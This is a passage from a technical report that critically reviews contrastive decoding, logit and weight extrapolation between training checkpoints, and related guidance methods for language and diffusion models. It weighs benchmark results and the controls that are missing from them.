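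Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined why these methods score well on POPE, a test made of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". On one part of the test, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Subtracting the scores for a noisy image raised this share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, the same method raised the share to 63.3% but lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. The noisy image made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting its scores pushed answers toward "yes" whatever the picture contained.

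Yin and colleagues then built sham methods that could not detect an invented object. One changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. It scored 89.6% on the first part of the test, higher than contrastive decoding.

The second cause was the mask, which can turn sampling into greedy decoding. Suppose the model gives "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12%, so the mask removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain over plain sampling to this effect. Their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B support this on two of three subsets, where the mask alone gained 1.3 and 1.2 points and the full method gained 1.4 and 1.3. On the third, the mask alone gained only 1.6 of the full method's 2.8 points.

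*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) measured how far the subtraction moved each answer to 9,000 POPE questions, and tested whether it moved wrong "yes" answers differently from right ones. With the noisy-image method, there was almost no difference. Given one wrong and one right "yes", the size of the shift identified the wrong one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the same constant to every answer, without a second run of the model, scored 86.9%, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods tested.

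They found the same in free descriptions of images. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 57.4% of sampled captions mentioned an absent object. The noisy-image contrast reduced that share to 57.2%, the mask alone to 53.4% and greedy decoding to 50.0%. When they replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size and kept the mask, the share was 51.4%. The caption tests covered three models and the internal analysis only one, so larger models might behave differently.

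The mechanism that raises scores on POPE does not transfer to GSM8K. Pushing a model toward "yes" helps if it answers "yes" too rarely, but no constant push makes a model write the right number at the end of a ten-line solution. Random noise is also an implausible explanation for gains over greedy decoding on GSM8K, because sampling adds noise and lowers LLaMA-65B's score by more than six points. The weak side differs too. The image methods use the same model with a damaged input, and Bendre and colleagues found that this run still encodes which objects are present almost as well as the normal run does, so the subtraction largely cancels the useful information. For text, the weak side is a separate small model that lacks some of the strong model's skill.

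The HellaSwag result deserves more suspicion. The model ranks a few given endings, so a uniform correction, such as a penalty on endings that are likely after any passage, could raise the score without better reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis did not test such a correction as a control. They also did not test whether a simple penalty on copying from the question would match the contrast on GSM8K. That penalty would be the closest text equivalent of the constant that Bendre and colleagues added.

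If a study compares contrastive sampling with plain sampling, but not with greedy decoding or the mask alone, its results don't show where the gain came from.

### Majority voting at equal computation

Voting is the obvious alternative, since it also needs no training. With LLaMA-65B on GSM8K, the most common answer among 20 sampled solutions was right 68.0% of the time, 17 points better than one greedy solution. That is about three times the gain from the contrast, but voting took 20 times the computation of a single solution, while the contrast added 3.25%.

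Voting doesn't help at that compute budget, because a vote between two solutions is either unanimous or tied, and so does no better on average than a single sample. A useful vote needs at least three solutions.

Contrastive decoding can also be combined with voting. On GSM8K, a vote over 20 contrastive solutions reached 74.0%, clearly better than a vote over 20 ordinary ones, and took roughly the computation of 21 ordinary solutions. On the other tests where O'Brien and Lewis tried this, the contrast added between zero and 3.8 points to the vote's accuracy.

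This favourable result depends on the weak model being one-fortieth the size of the strong one. With models of 8 and 1 billion parameters, the weak model adds about an eighth to the computation, so 20 contrastive solutions should be compared with a vote among 22 or 23 plain ones. With two models of equal size, the comparison should be with a vote among 40. O'Brien and Lewis had no reason to make these comparisons, but anyone using models closer in size would need to.

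### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody outside Meta can repeat the main experiment exactly, because Meta never published the 1.5B model. *DoLa* (2023), which proposes a rival method that contrasts layers within one model, came close by using the same LLaMA models with public weak models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Without contrast, its 65B model scored 51.2 on GSM8K, almost the same as O'Brien and Lewis's 51.0, so the set-ups were similar.

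The gain did not reappear. Most scores only matched the baseline, and only Meta's 33B model (also called 30B) beat it. The smallest weak model did better than the 7B one, in line with O'Brien and Lewis, but the paper reports trying many weak models without a significant improvement.

This suggests that the gain is fragile, and that a user who picks a publicly available small model may see no improvement. It doesn't refute the original result. The public weak models came from other training runs, so their mistakes may resemble LLaMA's less closely. *DoLa* also cites the 2022 version of contrastive decoding, which has no separate β, and promotes a method of its own.

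*Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) found that contrastive decoding slightly raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B, from 14.3% to 15.4%, and of a fine-tuned version, from 27.1% to 28.4%. Fine-tuning the weak model as well raised the fine-tuned version's accuracy to 33.1%. In this setting, unlike in the LLaMA experiments, a stronger weak model worked better.

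### Newer models

Results from LLaMA-65B are a poor guide to current models. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a model one-sixteenth the size, scored 81.7% on GSM8K and about 95% after further training. GSM8K now leaves little room for a decoding method to show a gain, and few studies have tested the original method on harder problems with recent models.

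*Less is More (2025)* describes a method that intervenes only at tokens where the model is uncertain. It normally uses classifier-free guidance, which contrasts the model with its own prediction under a different prompt. When the researchers substituted contrastive decoding on Ling-mini-2.0, a recent open model, they judged it less effective. Contrastive decoding also intervened at 16.6% of tokens, compared with 1.4% for guidance.

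The most encouraging recent results come from a variant without a small model. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model's predictions with those it makes when placeholders replace the tokens in its solution that it was most confident about. The subtraction is applied only at low-confidence tokens. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all using long chains of thought, on each of four mathematics competitions. The twelve gains ranged from 1.7 to 5.0 points and averaged 3.4.

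Each of these scores is an average over eight runs, which helps because scores on short competitions are noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME scores varied by about 5 points from run to run. If the Qwen3 models vary as much, the difference between two eight-run averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A gain of three or four points is therefore not convincing on its own. All twelve differences are in the same direction, which is much better evidence, although the researchers tuned the method's thresholds on AIME 2025, one of the four competitions.

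The study lacks a control that the image papers suggest it needs. The baseline is sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Tang and colleagues explain that subtracting a flatter distribution sharpens the model's choice at uncertain tokens, but lowering the temperature at those tokens would also sharpen it. They tested neither that change nor a majority vote.

A small model can also be useful without raising accuracy. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B twice at each step, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. They added five times the difference between the two outputs (brief minus thorough) to the large model's logits. Both outputs come from the small model, so this isn't a strong-minus-weak contrast. Over 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, the method cut the length of the reasoning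 by 31%. Accuracy went from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen count as unchanged. Most of the removed tokens were repeated checks after the right answer had already appeared. A model can recognize such checks largely by their form, which may be why one too weak to solve the problem can still do it.

The original method may produce smaller gains in newer models. Liu and colleagues measured the contrast for pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on GSM8K and a general-knowledge test. At 81.1% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the token that the contrast ranked first differed by a factor of less than 2.72. At those positions, with β = 0.5, the subtraction changes that token's weight by a factor of at most 1.65, which matters only when another token has a similar weight. But Liu and colleagues were studying speed, and their accuracy check compared faster and slower versions of contrastive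 decoding, so it did not measure the gain over the strong model alone.

### Why the decoding mode matters

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain-of-thought before answering, usually with sampling. When it is off, they answer more directly. A result found in one mode can reverse in the other.

Verma gives an example from reinforcement learning rather than contrastive decoding. After training Qwen3-14B, Verma tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with thinking off and greedy decoding. The score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from three problems to eight, and Verma recorded this as a success. With thinking on, however, the trained model averaged 22.2% over several runs, while the original averaged 45.8%. Verma concluded that the apparent gain came mostly from how the test extracted an answer from a single output, not from better reasoning.

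O'Brien and Lewis's experiments are close to the first of these settings. Their untuned models decoded greedily and wrote solutions of about 215 characters, while a Qwen3 model in thinking mode may write more than 10,000 tokens. The gain can vanish when the style of answering changes, as it did when their models answered without a chain-of-thought. The 5.8-point gain on short greedy solutions therefore may not carry over to long sampled ones.

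The limit on output length can mislead in the same way. If a model runs out of tokens before answering, the test counts the problem as wrong, so any method that shortens the reasoning can raise the score without making the reasoning better. Luo and Chen found this problem in a coding agent built on Qwen3-32B. In 16% to 20% of its turns, the agent used all its tokens on thinking and wrote no program. A rival method that cut off the thinking at 80% of the token limit raised the pass rate by 4.5 points, more than twice the gain from their own method.

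## Contrasting two checkpoints of the same model

A separately trained small model can be a poor choice of weak model, partly because its mistakes may not resemble the strong model's. An earlier checkpoint of the strong model avoids this problem, because the two checkpoints differ only by the training between them. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's scores isolates what that training changed. The drawback is having to run two full-size models.

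O'Brien and Lewis's partly trained weak model was also much smaller than their strong model, so their result does not isolate the effect of training.

### Contrast as extrapolation

Suppose a token's logit changes between two checkpoints. A simple guess at where further training would take it is to extend the line through the two values:

extrapolated logit = early + a × (later − early)

At a = 1 this gives the later checkpoint, values between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two, and values above 1 go past the later checkpoint. One can regroup the same formula as

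later + (a − 1) × (later − early)

which is contrastive decoding with the later checkpoint as the strong model, the early one as the weak model, and β = a − 1.

For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and the log-odds of the correct one (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) rise from −1.0 to 0.2 between the checkpoints. Its probability then rises from 27% to 55%. Extrapolating with a = 1.5 gives log-odds of −1.0 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, or a probability of 69%. Contrastive decoding with β = 0.5 gives the same result, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8.

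The rule also extends harmful changes. If training had lowered the log-odds of the right token from 1.0 to 0.2, the same step would lower them further to −0.2. Greedy decoding would then choose a wrong token, although it would still choose the right one using the later checkpoint alone.

When the checkpoints come from known training steps, each value of a corresponds to a target step. For example, with checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, a = 1.5 corresponds to step 450. Contrastive decoding between checkpoints is called logit extrapolation when it is treated as a forecast of further training. The forecast is accurate only to the extent that logits change linearly with training steps.

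### How straight the path is

RLVR takes a lot of compute. Training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems, took about 3,800 GPU-hours, and the steps get slower as the model learns to write longer solutions. In *Not All Steps are Informative*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for training steps that developers could skip.

They had the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write 64 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. They then computed the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in these solutions, and fitted a straight line to each token's values over training. They also fitted lines to a sample of the model's weights.

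R² measures how well such a line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. A later version of the paper covers 12 RLVR runs, spanning three training algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 for token log-probabilities and from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights. For comparison, a supervised fine-tuning run had medians of 0.34 and 0.43. Even in the RLVR runs, between a quarter and two-fifths of the tokens had an R² below 0.7.

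This regularity is surprising in a network as nonlinear as a transformer. Wang and colleagues attribute it to how little RLVR changes the weights. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so if both change at a steady rate, the output contains a term that grows with the square of time. They measured that term in one layer, and it was tiny compared with the linear terms. At first they also attributed much of the linearity to Adam, an optimizer that keeps the size of each update fairly steady. But a later run with plain gradient descent was about as linear, with a median R² of 0.81 for the weights.

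A high R² is weaker support for extrapolation than it looks, so extrapolation has to be judged by how well the resulting model performs. If a log-probability grew with the square root of the number of steps, a straight line would still fit it with an R² of 0.96. But extending the line through steps 0 and 300 to step 900 would predict three times the change seen by step 300, while the true change would be 1.7 times.

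The tokens that changed most also tended to change most steadily. Many were connecting words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore", along with the words that follow them. Tokens that carry out a calculation hardly changed. Extrapolation should therefore mostly strengthen habits like checking and revising, and do little for arithmetic.

### Results of logit extrapolation

Sampling from extrapolated logits raised the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 41.9% with standard RLVR to 44.6%. The average over four tests of mathematics and programming rose from 44.8% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues do not state which two checkpoints or what value of a produced these scores, so readers can't work out β or repeat the test exactly. It is also unclear which checkpoint produced the 41.9% baseline. It was probably one from after step 1,200, since standard training in another of their experiments had reached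 only 38.3% on AIME 2024 by then.

Logit extrapolation outperforms the further training it is meant to predict, which is odd because a perfect prediction would score the same as that training. Wang and colleagues suggest that late RLVR harms the model through overfitting and "entropy collapse", in which the model becomes so confident that its samples hardly vary. Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints would avoid that damage. They also found that the weights stop changing linearly near the collapse, but they could not tell which comes first. If they are right, logit extrapolation helps because it departs from the path that training would have taken.

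RLVR tends to make a model more confident, so extending its effect also makes sampling less random, which could explain some or all of the gain. A comparison with the later checkpoint at a lower temperature would show how much.

### Contrasting only some of the tokens

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, investigated how many of a trained model's token choices matter. They compared three RLVR models with their base models. DAPO-32B and ORZ-32B both come from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason-14B comes from Qwen3-14B-Base.

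Their first experiment let the trained model overrule the base model at selected positions:

1. The base model samples the next token.
2. A gate computes the trained model's log-probability for that token minus the base model's. A negative result means that training made the token less likely.
3. If the result is below a threshold, the trained model draws a new token. Otherwise the base model's token stays.

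At a threshold of −0.5, the gate rejects any token whose probability under the trained model is less than 61% of its probability under the base model. With DAPO-32B as the trained model, the gate rejected 8.8% of tokens, and the resulting solutions scored 52.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.6% for DAPO-32B alone. With ORZ-32B, it rejected 10.8% of tokens, and the solutions matched the score of ORZ-32B alone. With UniReason-14B, it rejected 5.4%, and the solutions scored within a point of UniReason-14B alone.

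Huang and colleagues also tried replacing tokens where the base model was uncertain, or where the two models' distributions differed most. Both worked, but took more replacements to reach the same accuracy. Random replacement was much worse. On a few problems, a small number of replacements lowered accuracy, apparently because the base model could not continue sensibly from an unfamiliar token.

This procedure shows that most of the benefit of RLVR comes from a minority of tokens, though that minority is still about 1,000 tokens in a solution of 10,000. It saves no computation, because both models run at every position.

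The algorithm used to train DAPO-32B helps explain the concentration, because the size of a token's push on the logits is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Other things being equal, a token at 20% gets 80 times the push of a token at 99%. When Huang and colleagues trained another model without letting it sample from the least likely 5% of the distribution, its accuracy dropped substantially.

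Their second experiment replaced simple overruling with extrapolation. DAPO-32B now proposed each token itself. If the gate rejected the token, the model drew a new one from the contrastive distribution, with β = 0.1 and the base model as the weak model. These are the average scores over 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem:

| Threshold | Share of tokens redrawn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 52.5 |
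| −0.5 | 1.8% | 54.0 |
| −0.2 | 5.2% | 55.3 |
| 0 | 20.0% | 55.1 |

Resampling about one token in twenty produced most of the gain, and resampling four times as many gave no further improvement. The gate depends on both models' predictions, unlike the plausibility mask.

The gate may also matter more than the extrapolation. Suppose the trained model assigns a wrong token 40% probability and the base model assigns it 50%, with the rest going to the right token. Contrastive decoding with β = 0.1 lowers the wrong token's probability from 40% to 39%. But the gate rejects this token at a threshold of −0.2, so it appears in the text only if the model draws it twice in a row. Redrawing alone cuts its probability to 16%, and adding the contrast lowers it only to 15.6%. The experiment lacks the obvious control of redrawing from DAPO-32B with β = 0.

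Huang and colleagues did run that control in the version where the base model proposes the tokens. They tried two values of β and five thresholds for each trained model. Averaging over those settings gives the following AIME 2024 scores:

| Model | Trained model alone | Redrawing only, average | Extrapolation, average | Extrapolation, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
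| ORZ-32B | 46.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| UniReason-14B | 54.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

Extrapolation beat redrawing alone in 26 of the 30 settings, so the contrast does seem to help. The evidence for a gain over the trained model is much weaker. The paper's main comparison uses the best setting for each model, chosen on the same 30 problems used to score it. Averaged over the settings, only DAPO-32B improved, and the other two models did slightly worse than they did alone.

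With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so the 2.8-point gain for DAPO-32B is less than the effect of one problem going from never solved to always solved. Drawing 32 solutions per problem reduces sampling noise but does not enlarge the set of problems. Near-identical settings also gave quite different results. Redrawing alone with ORZ-32B scored from 42.8% to 46.2%, although the share of replaced tokens only varied between 9.5% and 12.7%.

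The effect was smaller on Minerva, a larger test of 272 undergraduate science problems. Extrapolation beat redrawing in 10 of 12 settings, but the average gain was under half a point. For ORZ-32B, β = 0.05 raised accuracy, but β = 0.1 lowered it by about a point. These strengths are far below the 0.5 that O'Brien and Lewis used, and the best strength still varied from model to model.

### How early the weak checkpoint should be

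The RLVR experiments don't show much about which early checkpoint works best. The most direct evidence comes from using contrastive decoding for a different purpose, to write training text for new models. Ulm, Du and Snæbjarnarson (2025) did this in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, working within BabyLM, a challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million words.

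They trained models with about 100 million parameters on that much text and used a checkpoint from step 2,500 as the strong model. For the weak model, they tried earlier checkpoints, smaller models, and the strong model with parts of its attention randomly switched off. Each strong-weak pair continued short openings until it had produced about 100 million tokens, using the 2022 version of the contrastive decoding rule with a mask of α = 0.1. They then trained new models from scratch on 70% original and 30% generated text, ten times for each method.

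The table shows the average relative improvement over models that saw only the original text, across seven language tests:

| Source of the generated text | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.96% |
| Mask only, no contrast | 0.66% |
| Contrast with step 100 | 2.42% |
| Contrast with step 500 | 4.90% |
| Contrast with step 1,500 | 4.26% |
| Contrast with step 2,000 | 2.06% |

An intermediate checkpoint worked best as the weak model, while those from steps 100 and 2,000 did worse than ordinary sampling. The step-100 checkpoint has learned so little that its scores are almost no help in identifying the mistakes the strong model is prone to. The step-2,000 checkpoint is so similar to the strong model that the difference between their scores may be mostly noise. The best smaller model improved results by 3.66%, less than the checkpoints from steps 500 and 1,500 did.

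The order of these results is less certain than it appears in the table. The improvement of 4.90% is the best of a dozen contrastive settings, and the average combines very different measures. Most of the lead over ordinary sampling comes from two tests, one on giving the noun form of adjectives (70.6% compared with 64.7%) and one on tracking objects as they are moved around in a text (30.4% compared with 28.1%). Ordinary sampling did better on basic grammar and on predicting the next word of real text.

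Ulm and colleagues conclude that contrastive text helps most on tasks that require reasoning. Object tracking does require reasoning, but the noun test is about word formation, and none of the seven tests involves mathematics or programming, so the study is better evidence about the choice of checkpoint than about reasoning.

### Taking the same step in the weights

A user can also apply the formula to the weights themselves:

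new weights = later + β × (later − early)

Extrapolating the weights happens once, before any text is generated, and produces one ordinary model, so decoding needs no second forward pass or extra memory. For small steps, the result is nearly the same as contrastive decoding, because the logits change approximately in proportion to the weights, and scaling the weight change scales the logit change by the same factor. For larger steps, the two methods can diverge.

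Extrapolating weights is less flexible than extrapolating logits. The user can't restrict the contrast to selected tokens, as Huang and colleagues did, and every new value of β requires a new model. It also requires the weights of both checkpoints, while logit extrapolation needs only their scores.

ExPO (Zheng et al., 2025) applies this formula with a fixed β to a starting model and a partly trained one. Wang and colleagues instead set the multiple according to the training step they wanted to reach, and tested how far they could extrapolate. When they extrapolated from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at almost 36% for a target of step 900 (a = 3, or β = 2), then declined for later targets. Actual training reached 34.9% after 800 steps and 38.3% after 1,200, so the extrapolation replaced roughly 600 steps of training before accuracy began to fall.

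To get further, they alternated extrapolation with real training, which corrects the direction before errors build up. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100. Raising the learning rate tenfold was no substitute, since it lowered accuracy from 42% to 32%, which they attribute to noise in the individual updates.

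With 1,200 real steps, the alternating method scored higher than standard training on AIME 2024 (41.2% vs. 38.3%) but lower on programming problems (27.6% vs. 28.6%). These programming scores are pass@4, so they are not comparable with those in the logit experiment, which are averages over single attempts.

RELEX, the method proposed in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, uses every checkpoint from the start of a run instead of only two. For each weight matrix, it finds the single direction that accounts for most of the movement so far. It then measures how far the weights have moved in that direction at each step, fits a straight line to those distances, and extends it. The line fits closely, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Discarding movement in all other directions removes much of the noise that a line through two checkpoints would carry forward.

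The paper compares these methods at equal training cost. Each could use the first 15% of a 500-step RLVR run, or the first 20% for the largest model. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 19.1 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Logit extrapolation | 25.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| ExPO | 27.2 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Weight extrapolation from two checkpoints | 28.3 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
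| RELEX | 30.0 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| Full RLVR | 28.4 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Logit extrapolation came last of the four methods on every model, although it is the only one that needs two forward passes per token. The test was hard for it because reaching step 500 from step 75 takes a multiple of at least 6.7 (β = 5.7), more than ten times the strength O'Brien and Lewis used. The comparison also omits the score of the last checkpoint each method could use, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from extrapolation rather than from the training already done.

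RELEX did about as well as full training. On the MATH test, it scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% with the three models, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for full training. RELEX's scores are probably a little high, because the researchers tried four lengths for the observed part of the run, and for each model the main comparison uses the length with the highest MATH score at step 500. For Qwen3-8B, the four lengths gave scores from 84.7% to 87.7%.

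RELEX can fail badly when it extrapolates beyond the length of the original run. For Qwen3-8B, extrapolating from the first 50 steps gave 84.7% on MATH at step 500, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the model's 73.9% before RLVR. Extrapolating from the first 125 steps instead gave 85.6% at step 1,000. Qwen3-4B did worse with more observed steps, scoring 78.3% at step 1,000 when extrapolated from the first 50 steps and 50.9% from the first 125. Training for longer before extrapolating therefore doesn't reliably prevent the failure, and users have to check the extrapolated model on problems with known answers.

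Even when RELEX matches the accuracy of full training, it produces a different model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 500, the predicted weight change was 2.7 times as large as the real one, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same direction. The extrapolated model may therefore behave differently from the fully trained one on other tasks, even if their scores on mathematics tests match.

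## Why the difference can correct errors, and when it adds them

Contrastive decoding uses only the two models' scores and never checks whether an answer is correct, so whether it corrects a mistake depends on how the weak model's mistake compares with the strong model's.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, the strong model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.55, and β = 1. The contrast squares each token's probability under the strong model, divides it by the token's probability under the weak model, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the weak model gives the wrong token 0.80, the values before rescaling are 0.55² / 0.80 = 0.378 for the wrong token and 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.013 for the right one, so the wrong token's probability falls to 0.27. If the weak model gives the wrong token only 0.40, the values are 0.756 and 0.338, and the wrong token's probability rises to 0.69.

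| Weak model's probability for the wrong token | Probability after the contrast |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 |

The strong model is the same in every row. Greedy decoding switches to the right token only if the weak model gives the wrong one a probability above about 0.60, so the weak model has to favor the wrong token noticeably more than the strong model does. In the last row, the weak model would have chosen the right token, and the contrast pushes the strong model away from it. A similar error can occur inside a single looped model when a late pass through the layers overturns an earlier pass's correct answer, as the next section describes.

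The method therefore depends on the weak model usually being more wrong wherever the strong model errs. Researchers have offered three reasons to expect this: a weaker version of a model exaggerates the model's mistakes, tuning moves a model toward a reward, and larger models continue trends that began in smaller ones.

### Shared errors

The best evidence for shared errors comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, ran a strong model and a weaker version of it at every step and combined their predictions as

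weak + w × (strong − weak)

This is the contrastive decoding rule with w = 1 + β, applied to predicted images instead of token scores. They call it autoguidance.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" traces the errors to the training objective, which penalizes an image model heavily for assigning almost no probability to a real image, but only lightly for assigning some to a broken one. A model that can't fit the data precisely therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some of its samples fall far from any real image. A smaller or less trained version spreads its probability even more widely, in roughly the same places. The ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's therefore falls with distance from the real images, so moving stray samples toward a higher ratio brings them back. Language models are trained to minimize the negative log-probability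 of the actual next token, which creates a similar lopsided penalty, so the argument should carry over in principle.

Lowering the temperature also favors probable regions, but does so in the same way everywhere. On a two-dimensional toy dataset with a branching shape, the image-model equivalent of lowering the temperature emptied the outer branches, while autoguidance removed stray samples and kept the branches.

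To test the explanation, Karras and colleagues damaged a good image model in two ways. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and the other was extra noise in the input. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real ones; lower is better. The undamaged model scored 2.56.

| Damage to strong / weak model | Strong alone | Weak alone | With autoguidance |
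|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| 10% / 20% more input noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

In both cases, subtracting a much worse model restored quality to the level of the undamaged model. When one model had dropout and the other had input noise, no amount of guidance helped. The type of error therefore matters, and a weak model that is worse in a different way is no use. But in the cases that worked, the researchers deliberately gave both models the same faults, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary small model shares the faults of a large one.

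Autoguidance also worked with undamaged models. The same generator's score improved from 2.56 to 1.34 when the weak model was smaller and had received one-sixteenth of the training. The score was 1.51 with a weak model that was equally large but trained for less time, and 2.13 with one that was smaller but trained for just as long. Reducing the weak model's training helped more than reducing its size, as it did in Ulm and colleagues' experiments with text.

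Two models also differ by chance, for example in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Karras and colleagues argue that the gap in quality must be large enough for the shared errors to outweigh these random differences. This may be why the fully trained 7B model didn't help LLaMA-65B.

Damaging a finished model to create a weak one doesn't work, as Karras and colleagues report. Gu and Hou (2025) tested this approach in *In-situ Autoguidance* on the same image generator, using the intact model as the strong one and the same model with 10% dropout as the weak one. FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance, and a second measure of distance from real images worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Gu and Hou present this as a proof of concept, but neither measure improved. The failure fits the hypothesis, because a finished model's faults come from its limited size and training,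 and dropout adds faults of another type.

Karras and colleagues also tried a strong model whose weights were stored at reduced precision, with a copy at even lower precision as the weak model. The guidance was useless, even though both models had the same type of damage. Rounding errors may be too random for a coarser copy to exaggerate the finer copy's mistakes. If so, the two models need errors that point in the same direction, which is harder to check in advance than whether they have the same type of damage.

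### A different pattern in text diffusion

A September 2026 result is harder to reconcile with shared errors. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two continuous language diffusion models from scratch. Such models generate all the tokens of a text together by gradually removing noise from a numerical representation of it. The researchers then tried to guide each model with its own earlier checkpoints.

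Early in training, both models kept repeating the same phrases. The variety of their text then rose steeply, and after that its quality improved slowly. Only checkpoints from before the rise worked as weak models, and with any later checkpoint the output collapsed. An image model trained for 100,000 steps can use its checkpoint from step 30,000 as its weak model, but a text model at that stage is long past the rise.

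Shared errors cannot be the whole explanation, because later checkpoints resemble the finished model more closely but did not work better. The useful checkpoints also concentrate their probability on a few phrases, whereas the fault in Karras and colleagues' account is spreading it too widely. Dilip and colleagues suggest that guidance works here by steering the text away from this repetition. Li, Holtzman and colleagues subtracted a small model in 2022 for a similar reason, since small models repeat themselves more.

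Guidance still worked better when the weak model was related to the strong one. A separately trained one-layer model could barely guide one of the finished models, while a small network attached to that model's own first layer guided it well. Dilip and colleagues conclude that the reasons guidance works "remain not fully understood".

The rule about very early checkpoints can't be assumed to apply directly to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. LLaMA-65B benefited from contrast with a 7B checkpoint trained on 130 billion tokens, which was presumably well past any stage of constant repetition. And the checkpoint experiments with diffusion models measured fluency and variety, not whether the reasoning was correct.

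### The difference as a reward

If the strong model is a tuned version of the weak one, the difference between them has a more precise meaning. Many tuning methods maximize a reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The objective is

average reward − κ × KL(tuned, start)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_tuned(y) / p_start(y)) over the answers y that the tuned model gives. κ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers call this coefficient β, but this report uses β for the contrast strength.

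One can solve for the best possible model in three steps:

1. Define a target distribution p*(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y)/κ) / Z, where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Rewrite the objective in terms of the target. It becomes κ log Z − κ × KL(tuned, p*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best tuned model is p* itself.
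3. Take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = κ × log(p_tuned(y) / p_start(y)) + κ log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log-ratio ranks the answers exactly as the reward does. Researchers call κ times this log-ratio the implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) builds on this relation and needs no separate reward model.

The same solution predicts what tuning with a weaker penalty would have produced. Dividing κ by a number λ multiplies the exponent by λ, which gives

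p_start × (p_tuned / p_start)^λ

up to rescaling. With λ = 1 + β, this equals p_tuned × (p_tuned / p_start)^β, which is contrastive decoding. A contrast with β = 0.5 therefore imitates tuning with two-thirds of the penalty, and β = 1 imitates tuning with half of it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this result so that developers could try out different penalties without retraining.

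Suppose a right and a wrong answer start out equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and κ = 1. Tuning raises the odds of the right answer to exp(1), a probability of 73%. With κ = 0.5, the odds would be exp(2), a probability of 88%. Contrasting the κ = 1 model with its starting point at β = 1 gives the right answer a weight of 0.73² / 0.5 and the wrong answer 0.27² / 0.5. After normalizing, the right answer's probability is also 88%.

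### Whole answers and single tokens

This match is exact only if the rule applies to complete answers. That would require summing over every possible answer, and there are far too many, so Liu and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step. The log-ratio of an answer is still the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, but rescaling at each token loses information about what could come later.

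Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by a rough estimate, and the algebra either is correct or contains a slip. Let exp(r/κ) be 3 for correct algebra, 1 for algebra with a slip, and 2 for an estimate.

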